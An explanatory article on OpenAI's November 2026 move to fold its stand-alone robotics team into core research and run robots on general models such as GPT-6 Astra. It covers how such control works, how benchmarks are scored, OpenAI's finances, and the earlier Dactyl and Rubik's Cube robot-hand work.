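# OpenAI's November 2026 decision to disband its robotics team and run robots on general models

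## How AI models control robots

In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disbanded its stand-alone robotics team and moved the staff to other parts of the company (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). OpenAI says it is staying in robotics and expects to control robots with the general-purpose models it builds for language, code and images.

A robot works in a loop. Its cameras and joint sensors measure the current situation, a program picks an action, the motors carry the action out, and the sensors measure again. Roboticists call the program that picks the action a policy. It can be a page of hand-written rules or a neural network with billions of parameters, so long as it takes in what the robot senses and puts out what the robot does next. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, write this as

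$$u_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t, \ell)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the instruction ("put the block in the bowl"), $H_t$ is the record of all observations and commands so far, and $u_t$ is the next command. The loop matters because a movement can miss its target. If the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the block, the next camera image shows the error and the next command can correct it.

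### From a target position to moving joints

An action is whatever command the robot's control interface accepts, and policies rarely set motor currents. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, by the research team at the robot company Galbot (Galbot Team, 2026), gives a target pose, a joint increment and a navigation move as examples. The command for an arm often specifies a target position and rotation for the end effector (the gripper or hand at the end of the arm) and how far the gripper should open.

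The arm's motors turn its joints rather than moving the gripper directly. The arm's geometry determines the gripper's pose $x$ from the joint angles $q$, written $x = f(q)$. Inverse kinematics finds joint angles $q^*$ that put the gripper in a desired pose $x^*$, so that $f(q^*) = x^*$. There may be several solutions, such as elbow up and elbow down, or none if the target is out of reach.

A low-level controller then drives each joint towards its angle. A common method, proportional–derivative control, sets the torque on each joint to

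$$\tau = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

so that the pull grows with the remaining error and a braking term grows with the joint's speed. Controllers often repeat this sum hundreds of times a second. The policy above them can be far slower, which is why the Galbot Team report controller frequency and reasoning speed as separate quantities.

This bottom layer has no information about blocks or bowls, so it will move the gripper accurately to a target even if the target is wrong. Zhou and colleagues' interface rejects any small step that would exceed the arm's joint limits, but this does not prevent a collision or a failed grasp. Another part of the system has to choose good targets, and since 2022 researchers have given language models three different shares of that job.

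### Planning steps for other software: SayCan, 2022

The earliest of the three arrangements is now history. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chose what a kitchen robot should do next and separately trained policies did the moving. The robot had a repertoire of 551 skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the can". For every candidate skill SayCan multiplied two probabilities:

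$$p(\text{skill is a useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

SayCan scored each of the robot's skills by multiplying two numbers. A language model estimated how likely the skill was to help carry out the instruction, and a value function, trained by trial and error in simulation, estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it in its current situation. The robot ran the skill with the highest product, then SayCan added that skill to the text of the plan and repeated the calculation to choose the next one. Without the value function, the language model could rank "pick up the apple" first in a room with no apple.

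The team also released a tabletop version, and its demonstration task was to move coloured blocks into matching bowls. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time, only produced instructions such as "pick up the blue block and place it in the blue bowl". An object detector replaced the value function, and a separate network, CLIPort, turned each instruction into a place to grasp and a place to let go.

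On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged the chosen steps correct 84% of the time, and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning therefore accounted for more failures than movement in the mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been learned, and slightly fewer in the real one. When the team added drawers, the plans were right for all 21 requests, but the robot succeeded in 33% of them. This result is consistent with Williams (2026), who in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes generating the movements as the bigger bottleneck for many real tasks.

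A language model can also write a program instead of choosing from a menu. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, places SayCan at one end of a spectrum and Code as Policies, a 2023 system, at the other. A program of that kind might use a detector to locate the block, compute a grasp point and call a function that moves the arm. People can store, rerun and repair the program, but it still relies on perception and movement functions that someone else has supplied.

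### Training on robot demonstrations: RT-2, 2023

Google then combined the planner and the mover in one model. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that answer questions about images and trained them further on robot demonstrations, so that the models output movements. They called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The robot data came from 13 robots operating in an office kitchen over 17 months and, by Williams's account, totaled 130,000 demonstrations.

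The team wrote movements as text. They divided the range of each continuous part of an action into 256 equal bins, so each action became eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation and one for its opening. A Google DeepMind slide deck, *RT 2* (2024), gives the example "1 127 115 218 101 56 90 255", in which the second number, 127, is in the middle of its range. During robot tasks, the software allowed the model to output only valid action numbers, because the arm could not act on other text.

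For the block and the bowl, RT-2 would take a camera image and the instruction and output one such string. The arm would move a little, the camera would take a new image, and RT-2 would output the next string, without anyone writing a list of steps or a menu of skills.

Brohan and colleagues kept web images and text in the training mix alongside the robot data, and found that this helped the robot generalize. RT-2 could follow kinds of commands that the robot data did not contain, such as placing an object on a particular number or icon. The web data widened the range of things it could pick up and places it could put them, but it still needed new robot demonstrations to learn new kinds of movement.

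Size was the other constraint. The versions ranged from 5 to 55 billion parameters, and the largest was too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a cloud service and returned one to three commands a second. The 5-billion-parameter version returned about five.

Later VLAs work around this in different ways. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a two-part model for humanoid robots, in which the vision-language part runs ten times a second. π0.5, from the startup Physical Intelligence, outputs movements in batches. The version that *RoboQuest* (2026) tested produces 20 at a time, enough for one second. All of these are dedicated robot models, meaning their makers trained them on robot data to control robots. Much of that data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while software records the images and movements.

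### Direct and hybrid control: GPT-6 Astra, 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented it as a computer-use model and included no robot tests in the benchmark tables, but researchers connected it to robot arms. Williams writes that earlier general-purpose models had mostly given high-level instructions to a robotics model, whereas Astra can specify the exact positions the gripper should reach. In this arrangement, called direct control, the general-purpose model outputs the target positions itself, with no learned robot policy between it and the robot.

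A model cannot do this alone. It needs software, called a harness, to fetch images, pass commands to the arm and keep a record. The harness that Zhou and colleagues built gives Astra five tools, which it would use in the block task roughly as follows.

1. Astra calls Observe and receives camera images and the arm's current position. An optional tool, Reference, can add a recorded demonstration.
2. Astra calls Act with a shift in metres, a rotation, a gripper value between 0 and 1, and a limit on how many steps the controller may take. To approach the block this might be ten centimetres forward and six down, with the gripper open.
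3. The controller adds the shift to the gripper's measured position and moves there in small checked steps.
4. The harness returns new images and the distance that remains between the gripper and its target. If the gripper stopped short, the next command can make up the difference.
5. Further Act calls close the gripper, lift the block, carry it over the bowl and release it.
6. Astra calls Status, which runs the simulator's own test of whether the task is complete. If the test passes, Finish ends the attempt; otherwise the loop continues until the budget runs out.

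Astra's output looks much like RT-2's, with a shift, a rotation and a gripper value. RT-2 learned its format and its movements from robot demonstrations, while Astra fills in the arguments of a tool, as it would when operating any other software, and Zhou and colleagues gave it no task-specific policy training. The drawback is inference latency, the time the model takes to produce its next output, which makes Astra pause for seconds between movements.

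In hybrid control, a general-purpose model checks, corrects or steers a learned policy. In the Galbot Team's version for robot arms, the policy π0.5 proposes a sequence of 50 small movements, and the general-purpose model Astra either approves up to the first 15 or substitutes a correction of one to five movements. If π0.5 reached for the red block when the instruction called for the blue one, Astra could redirect the gripper and then return control to π0.5. SayCan also used a language model to direct learned skills, but the model chose one whole skill at a time and could not adjust the movements within it. For humanoids, the Galbot Team use another hybrid, in which Astra sends speeds or body targets to a controller that already handles the robot's whole body.

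### What a benchmark result measures

Researchers run most of these tests in simulation because simulated trials are easy to repeat. A simulator can start every system from the same arrangement of block and bowl, read the block's exact coordinates to judge the outcome, and pause while a slow model computes. Tests on a physical arm have none of these advantages. Contact and friction may also differ from the simulation, and Li and colleagues call the resulting difference in behaviour by its usual name, the sim-to-real gap.

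Judgments of whether a robot succeeded can be unreliable in either setting. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed simulated attempts in which about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Automatic judges that work from images are also unreliable. On a benchmark of robot outcomes, the best of thirteen reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

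The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a test in which Astra, controlling the robot directly, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, or 95%. With only 20 attempts, a system with a true success rate of 85% would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

Other benchmarks give partial credit, so an arm that lifts the block and then drops it beside the bowl scores more than one that never touches it. The choice of measure changes how large a difference looks. On ten two-armed tasks from a simulated benchmark called RoboDojo, the Galbot Team recorded both:

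| Arrangement | Success rate | Partial-credit score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (Astra with π0.5) | 48% (24 of 50) | 62.60 |
| Direct (Astra alone) | 26% (13 of 50) | 37.81 |

Hybrid control's success rate was about 1.8 times that of direct control, and its score was about 1.7 times as high. These ratios are close, so the larger risk is mistaking a score of 62.60 for a 63% completion rate. The robot with that score finished fewer than half of its tasks.

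The results in both columns depend on more than Astra. In the hybrid runs, π0.5 supplied most of the movement, and Zhou and colleagues say that in hybrid systems in general, success is hard to attribute to the general-purpose model. The direct-control runs had no learned policy, but they still relied on the harness, the available commands and the controller, all of which the Galbot Team count as part of what they measured.

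The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. Li and colleagues describe a robot-programming system called ASPIRE, whose average success rate on a simulated benchmark rose from 14% to 62% when its developers added a library of stored skills and software for recording and replaying failures. Outside robotics, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar games with software that carried forward the model's own notes, and 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning between requests.

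The choice of commands has a similar effect on a physical robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that the data company Toloka tested Astra in two roles on the same two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts when it picked ready-made motions from text descriptions, and in 90% of attempts on a harder test when it steered by camera. This was the vendor's own trial, but the results suggest that how well a model picks from motions someone else wrote can be a poor measure of its ability to control a robot.

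One remedy is to change only the model. *RoboQuest* runs each of six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the same 500 attempts in the same harness. The models can therefore be compared under those conditions, but a different harness could change their ranking.

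## What OpenAI changed in November 2026, and its reasons

On November 13, 2026, the business magazine Fortune reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate robotics team. A company spokesperson confirmed the reorganization to Shao, who wrote the article. The robotics researchers now belong to OpenAI's main research group and report to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff went to the Applied organization, a larger division under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

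The spokesperson told Fortune that robotics is still a core part of OpenAI's long-term vision and that the company made the change to speed up the work. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that outsiders had seen almost no sign of the change. Five months earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had been publicly recruiting for the team.

Fortune's Shao found OpenAI's booth empty, with no OpenAI logo, at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Austin, Texas, that week. The conference's app and floor plan both showed OpenAI at booth #208. Shao infers that the reorganization was recent, because OpenAI had registered for the booth before it happened. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't date the reorganization precisely, because companies book conference space well ahead and can drop out for many reasons.

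OpenAI did not disclose the number of people who moved or the date, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) adds that the company has not published the budget or the division of staff and computing power. The company also has not explained what will happen to its data-collection laboratory and its prototype robot.

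It is also unclear who leads robotics now. Chen and Brockman run much larger groups, and OpenAI has not named anyone to lead robotics across both. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) describes a post in which Altman said the team had grown out of research on simulating the physical world under Aditya Ramesh. It is not publicly known whether Ramesh still directs the researchers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had been responsible for robotics and consumer hardware, resigned in March 2026.

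The exact date of the decision is not known, but the team was still hiring in September, and the change had happened by the time Fortune published its report. At least one person outside OpenAI, the roboticist Guanya Shi, had heard about it before Fortune called. Some coverage says the team lasted 166 days, which is 宋's count from May 31, when Altman announced OpenAI Robotics and its first job openings, to November 13. That count covers only the time the team had a public name. The researchers had been at work for much longer, since OpenAI had rebuilt its robotics group in 2024.

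### "Disbanded" or "merged"

Fortune's headline used the word "disbands", which annoyed some people at OpenAI. David Schnurr, an engineer there, replied on X that the company was still working on robotics and had 15 robotics positions open. 钟 compares that with more than 800 openings across the company. Another user asked Schnurr whether OpenAI meant to have Astra control the robots directly. Schnurr had not answered by the time 钟's article appeared on November 14.

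Schnurr's reply is consistent with Fortune's report. Shao wrote that OpenAI had disbanded its "stand-alone" team, and the same article gave the company's position that it was reorganizing robotics rather than leaving it. OpenAI "disbanded" the unit but "merged" its research into Chen's group, where it continues. Readers who saw only the headline could easily have thought that OpenAI had given up on robots, as it did when it closed its first robotics team in 2020, and Schnurr was right to correct that.

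"Merged" describes only part of the change. The researchers joined the people who build OpenAI's general-purpose models, while the applied and hardware staff moved under a different executive. 凤凰网 suggests that OpenAI could use its data-collection and hardware work to test the general models on real robots. If it does, two divisions will have to cooperate on work that one team could previously have arranged itself.

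OpenAI has described the break-up of another team in similar terms. Earlier in 2026, according to the Israeli technology news site Calcalistech, it decided to divide the work of its Preparedness team, which had studied how AI models might cause catastrophes, among existing groups. OpenAI called this a deeper integration of safety into development and denied that it was a retreat. It may have been right in both cases, but a company would probably use the same words whether it was strengthening a programme or slowly winding it down. Staff numbers and computing power a year from now would be much better evidence than the wording.

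### From Sora to Astra

OpenAI's stated reason is that its researchers changed their minds about which models to build on. The spokesperson told Fortune that at the start of 2026 they assumed the best way to make capable robots was to build on models such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator. To make a convincing video of a falling cup, a model has to get the fall right, so it must have learned something about how objects behave. According to 宋, the plan was for video models to acquire this physical intuition first, and for OpenAI then to transfer it to robot policies.

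Then the general-purpose models turned out to work on robots without that intermediate stage. The spokesperson named Astra as one of them. OpenAI therefore moved its robotics researchers to the teams that build those models. 钟 reports that the company thinks this is now the faster way to general-purpose embodied AI, meaning AI that can operate many kinds of machine in the physical world.

Results that were public before Fortune asked about the team fit OpenAI's explanation. The week after Astra's September 3 release, Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI robotics employee, posted a demonstration in which the model used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. Williams calls the results after five iterations "astonishingly good". In October, Nvidia published simulated tests in which Astra beat the best dedicated robot model on the same benchmark.

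The Fortune article appeared ten weeks after Astra's release, which is quick for a reorganization of this kind. But OpenAI's staff could have tried the model on robots before its release, and the spokesperson referred to general-purpose models in the plural, so OpenAI may have begun to change its mind earlier in the year. The spokesperson did not tell Fortune which result decided the matter.

A general-purpose model's ability to operate a robot arm does not by itself show that it is the best way to run one. Radar Digital cautions that the Nvidia results do not establish an advantage on physical robots, where response time and computing cost matter more. OpenAI may expect its next few models to control robots better than Astra does now. That would be a sensible reason to put roboticists next to the people who train those models, but the improvement is still a forecast.

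In a broader interpretation, Shi, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, told Fortune that the reorganization signals that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem". Robotics would be one more application of general intelligence, like the coding, legal and financial tools that companies now build on the same underlying models. A legal tool of this kind needs documents, software and some checking around the model, but not a separate legal intelligence trained from scratch. A robot would likewise need a harness, a controller and a body, with a general-purpose model making the decisions.

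Shi was interpreting OpenAI's view and did not say that robotics had stopped being special. Shao then writes that OpenAI "seemed to confirm this view", which goes a little beyond what the spokesperson said. The company told Fortune that its general models can be applied directly to robots, but did not say that they are sufficient or that it will never again train a model on robot data. The comparison with legal software also fits the researchers better than the hardware staff, since OpenAI still employs people to design motors and robot bodies and has said it is developing a humanoid.

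### Losses, a funding round and "side quests"

In Fortune, Shao also connects the reorganization to OpenAI's finances, though the reasons Shao attributes to the spokesperson are technical. Shao points out that OpenAI is under pressure to control its costs and focus on a few core products while it tries to close a funding round and prepares for a possible initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in early 2027.

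The article's loss figure of $10.9 billion for the latest quarter comes from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the main numbers for both quarters. The last row is a calculation from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
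|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss leaves out the cost of the shares that OpenAI gives its employees. That cost was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the loss including it would be about $13.5 billion. 金融界 also warns against treating an operating loss as cash spent, since the two follow different accounting rules.

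OpenAI lost more money than in the previous quarter, but revenue grew by almost half and the loss per dollar of sales fell by more than a quarter. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) takes a gloomy view of the trend, stressing how far the company still is from a profit. Investors can also compare OpenAI unfavorably with its main competitor, Anthropic, which reported revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter, though Dina notes that the two companies count sales through partners differently.

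The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI aimed to raise $20 billion in its funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. On November 8, EconoTimes reported that the round was still open, citing OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. A company raising that much has good reason to show investors a short list of priorities. OpenAI is prioritising business customers, who Brockman says now supply more than half of its revenue. 金融界, citing The Information, says that OpenAI has put more resources into Codex, its coding tool, and dropped some other projects, including a video app.

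Sources disagree about who told staff to drop the "side quests", and when. Shao says Altman did so "last year", which would be 2025. 宋 says Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications business, told employees in March 2026 to focus on the core business and not be distracted by side projects, but elsewhere attributes an order to cut every side quest to Altman. 钟 also names Altman and 2025, but that article mostly retells Fortune's, so it adds no independent support. Both versions could be true if Altman raised the subject in 2025 and Simo returned to it in March. 宋's version gives a specific month and fits the cutbacks to Sora, which 宋 places after Simo's instruction.

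Whoever gave the instruction and whichever date is correct, it came before Altman's public recruiting drive of May 31. OpenAI was therefore still willing to expand robotics several months after its leaders had told staff to concentrate on the core business, and was not yet treating robotics as a side quest.

Months before Astra's release, however, OpenAI's leadership was already looking for another way to pay for robots. According to 凤凰网, The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Altman had considered turning robotics and consumer hardware into independent businesses that could raise money from outside investors. OpenAI did not go ahead, partly because it might still have had to include their assets and losses in its own accounts, as a parent company generally must for a business it controls. That would have mattered only if OpenAI had wanted, at least in part, to get the costs off its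 books.

### How far the two motives can be separated

The timing favours the technical explanation over cost-cutting. In the second quarter, OpenAI was losing $1.50 for every dollar it earned, yet it was still advertising robotics jobs. By November, when it disbanded the team, its finances looked better relative to sales. OpenAI had been under cost pressure throughout, but a general-purpose model that could control a robot arm this well was new. The researchers' reassignment also supports the technical explanation. A company that mainly wanted to save money on robotics could have dismissed them or moved them to coding tools, but OpenAI says they will work on robotics within the core research group.

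This evidence is weaker than it looks, because financial pressure can change while the quarterly loss stays about the same. An approaching IPO makes a long-term project harder to justify, regardless of the latest margin. OpenAI has also not said how many of the researchers still work on robots. If most of them now work on general models without using robots, the transfer to Chen's group would amount to a cut in robotics research, even though nobody lost a job.

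OpenAI's robotics plan at the start of the year depended on video-model research. By Shao's account, OpenAI later cut back Sora to free computing power for work with better commercial prospects. That may have weakened the plan before Astra provided an alternative. Research on simulating the world could have continued after the product shrank, and Altman's May announcement suggests that some of it did, inside the robotics team. Still, the technical reasons for leaving the Sora route and the financial reasons for spending less on Sora would have reinforced each other.

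The technical and financial motives also lead to the same decision. If Astra's successors can run robots, then a separate robotics model is a second expensive training programme that OpenAI may not need. 凤凰网 argues that the robotics work can share the results of training the core model, so the return on a separate one needs to be reassessed. 宋 likewise concludes that technical progress gave OpenAI a reason to reconsider the separate team and that rising spending made the question urgent.

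The cost of a separate robotics team is unknown, and it may have been small compared with the company's losses. If the team spent $100 million a quarter, for example, it would account for less than 1% of the $10.9 billion. Closing a team of that size would save relatively little money, but it could free computing power and senior managers' attention. Fortune's description of the "side quests" policy suggests that these were scarcer than money.

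Other companies responded differently to the same technical developments. Google and Nvidia have continued to train dedicated robot models, and 凤凰网 describes a Google factory trial that pairs a reasoning model with another trained on robot movements. Investment in the field also continued. During the 166 days that 宋 counts, the robot maker NEURA announced funding of up to $1.4 billion, and Figure, a humanoid-robot company and former OpenAI partner, planned to use as many as 100,000 graphics processors to train its models. Astra's abilities gave OpenAI a good reason to bring roboticists into its core research group, but did not require it to give up a separate team. A company with more money to spare might have kept one in case general-purpose models prove too slow or too clumsy.

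OpenAI has not published figures for robotics spending, staff or computing power before and after the change, though these would largely settle the question. The number of job openings is a poor substitute. Business Insider counted 27 in September and Schnurr gave 15 in November, but the two may have counted differently, and a vacancy disappears from the list whether OpenAI fills or cancels it.

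## OpenAI's first robotics team: Dactyl, the Rubik's Cube and the 2020 closure

OpenAI first set out to build a robot in June 2016, when it was a six-month-old non-profit. In a post on its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) planned to teach an off-the-shelf robot basic housework. The four founders who signed the post, including Altman and Brockman, wanted the robot mainly as a test for general learning algorithms, which were OpenAI's real aim. The programme therefore depended on robots remaining a good way to develop such algorithms.

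A month later, Keay (2016) reported in *Elon Musk's OpenAI is turning warehouse bots from Fetch Robotics into home helpers* that OpenAI was using warehouse robots for the household work. But the team's best-known results came from simulation. That year OpenAI had launched Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Gym gave every task the same interface, in which the program sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward. In 2017 OpenAI added Roboschool, a free set of simulated robots, because many of Gym's robot tasks needed a physics simulator that then required a paid licence.

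The first Gym tasks included Atari games and balancing a pole. In February 2018, OpenAI added tasks for training physical robots to pick up and move objects, according to The Register's *Wanna build an AI robot?* (2018). *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI's technical report on them, describes pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks for a Fetch arm, and tasks in which a five-fingered hand turns an object. The team's first big result on a real robot was on one of the hand tasks, rotating a block.

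### Dactyl: turning a block in the hand

OpenAI named the system Dactyl. It used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has 24 joints pulled by 20 pairs of tendons. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few laboratories had adopted it. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) attributed this to the difficulty of controlling such a complex system. The hand, which is still sold, weighs 4.3 kilograms according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands.

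The hand had to turn a block on its palm until the block was within 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, of a target orientation. The software then set a new target. An attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

Sixteen motion-capture cameras tracked markers on the fingertips. The block's position came either from more markers or from three ordinary cameras and a neural network. About 12 times a second, the policy chose one of 11 small angle changes for each of the 20 joints it could drive. A low-level controller running at about 1,000 cycles a second carried out the changes.

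The policy learned entirely in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, without human demonstrations. Its reward at each step was

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle between the block's current orientation and the target. Turning the block from 1.0 radian away to 0.8 earned 0.2. Reaching the target earned 5 more, and dropping the block cost 20. A second network estimated how much reward would follow from each situation, and the training algorithm used those estimates to shift the policy towards actions that did better than expected. The second network could see exact speeds and angles that the team could not measure reliably on the real hand. This did no harm, because only the policy had to run on the robot.

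The simulator ran on 384 machines and produced about two years of experience an hour, which would have been impossible to collect on a real hand. Training used the same software as OpenAI Five, the company's system for playing the video game Dota 2.

### Domain randomization

The simulated hand was a rough copy of the real one. It applied force directly to the joints, without tendons, and treated soft fingertips as rigid. A policy trained on one such simulation can learn to exploit its errors. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used domain randomization, which gives each attempt a slightly different simulated world. If the ranges are wide enough, a policy that works across them should also work on the real hand. The team varied the block's size by up to 5% either way, friction by up to 30%, and the masses of the block and hand by up to 50%. They also added action delays, sensor noise and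 small random pushes, and varied the colours and lighting in the images that trained the vision network.

Learning to rotate the block took about 100 simulated years with randomization (50 hours of real time), compared with about three years without it (1.5 hours). To measure the benefit of randomization, the team left out parts of it and ran each resulting policy ten times on the physical hand.

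| Left out of training | Median targets in a row | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 50 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 45 |
| Variation in physics, such as size and friction | 2 | 7 |
| Effects missing from the simulator, such as delays | 2 | 16 |
| All of these | 0 | 6 |

Even with only ten attempts per row, this is strong evidence that randomization allowed the skill to transfer to the real hand. The full policy still performed worse there, reaching a median of 13 targets compared with 50 in simulation. Its attempts on the real hand ranged from one target to 50.

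Memory also improved performance. The policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and a version without memory reached a median of 3.5 targets. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, researchers could tell from its internal state, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the policy was using its first few movements to infer the properties of its environment.

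The skill was narrow. After further training on an eight-sided prism, the hand reached a median of five targets, and it never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a sphere. The hand also broke often, and repairs could change how it behaved.

### Automatic domain randomization, step by step

OpenAI's next target was a Rubik's Cube, which it had been working towards since May 2017. A cube is much harder to simulate than a block because its 26 visible pieces rub, catch and flex. Someone also had to choose the domain randomization ranges by hand. Ranges that are too narrow do not prepare the policy for the real robot, but widening them too far can stop it from learning at all.

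Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, made the choice automatic. For each physical parameter $\lambda_i$, the simulator draws a value evenly from a range:

$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L,\ \phi_i^H)$$

In ordinary domain randomization, people fix the two ends of the range before training. In automatic domain randomization (ADR), the software moves them during training according to how well the policy performs there. For cube size, the parameter sets the width as

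$$\text{width} = 57\ \text{mm} \times e^{0.15\lambda}$$

and the procedure runs as follows.

1. Both ends of the range start at $\lambda = 0$, so every simulated cube is 57 mm wide.
2. In about half of the runs, the simulator draws every parameter from within its current range, and the policy trains on the result.
3. In the other half, the software picks one parameter and sets it to one end of its range, for instance the largest cube so far allowed. It draws the other parameters as usual and counts how many moves the policy completes, up to 50.
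4. After 240 such results for the same end, the software averages them. If the average is 20 moves or more, it shifts that end outward by 0.02. If the average is 10 or fewer, it shifts the end back by 0.02. Anything in between leaves the range alone.
5. The software clears those results and starts collecting again.

The first widening raises the largest cube from 57 mm to about 57.2 mm, a change small enough that a policy that works well at the old size can still cope. By the end of training the cubes ranged from 49 to 66 mm, or about 50 net steps at each end. The same procedure adjusts the ranges for friction, gravity and the other parameters, each at its own rate.

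ADR can only vary what the simulator represents. For everything else, the team used small networks with random weights to disturb the hand's movements and push on the cube. They also tried training an opponent to find the most harmful disturbances, but the random networks worked better, probably because they were more varied.

The fairest test of ADR used the old block task. Akkaya and colleagues trained two policies for 14 days each, with the same settings apart from the randomization. On the real hand, the policy trained with the manually set ranges from 2018 averaged 2.7 targets in a row, and the one trained with ADR averaged 13.3. A policy trained for much longer with ADR averaged 32. When the team reran the original 2018 policy, its average had fallen from 18.8 to 4.0. The hand and its surroundings had presumably changed since 2018, and the manually set ranges had evidently suited their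 earlier state.

### How often the hand solved the cube

An existing program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the neural network only had to carry them out. The top face was by far the easiest for the hand to turn, so the software converted each move into a "flip", which brings the required face to the top, and a quarter turn of that face.

The team measured success by giving the robot a solved cube and asking for a fixed scramble of 43 moves, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. They reasoned that scrambling takes the same finger work as solving and is easier to set up without mistakes. The test was long, since no cube needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve and nearly all need fewer. A separate, uncut video shows the hand solving a scrambled cube.

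Most of the trials used a modified cube whose internal sensors sent the angle of each face to the computer by Bluetooth. Cameras supplied only the cube's position and orientation. For the trials in the last row below, cameras also supplied the face angles, and the only change to the cube was a corner cut from each centre sticker.

| Training | Face angles from | Average moves | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
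|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months (best policy) | Sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months (best policy) | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, reports success rates of 60% for cubes that need 15 quarter turns and 20% for the hardest. These figures come from ten attempts, so 20% means two successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. The individual results show how much depended on luck. One failed attempt stopped at 42 moves, one short of the full scramble, and two of the six "half" successes ended exactly at the 22-move threshold.

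OpenAI trained the best policy for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, giving it about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The network had about 14 million parameters, which is small by later standards.

The team also disturbed the hand while it worked by putting a rubber glove on it, tying fingers together, covering it with a blanket, and prodding the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not been trained with any of these disturbances but could still complete several flips and turns in each case. Akkaya and colleagues did not record success rates, so the tests show that the hand could keep working but not how much its performance fell.

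The team measured adaptation more carefully in simulation, over 10,000 trials. In the trials that reached 50 flips, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later flips took about 4. When the team disabled a random joint partway through, the failure rate jumped, then fell as the policy adjusted, although the policy never did as well as it had with every joint working. The network's weights stayed fixed during the trials, so the improvement came from its memory.

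The team took far longer to solve the cube with a real robot hand than with a simulated one. According to Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, it solved the cube in simulation in two months, then needed another year to turn a wooden block with the real hand and 14 more months to solve the cube with it.

### The dispute over "solving"

The announcement drew criticism within days, mostly because of its title. Gary Marcus, an AI critic who was then chief executive of a robotics company, called the post misleading. He argued that readers would take "solving" to mean that the network had worked out the moves, when a conventional algorithm had done that, and suggested "manipulating" instead. The Next Web reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism". Marcus replied that the objections were facts.

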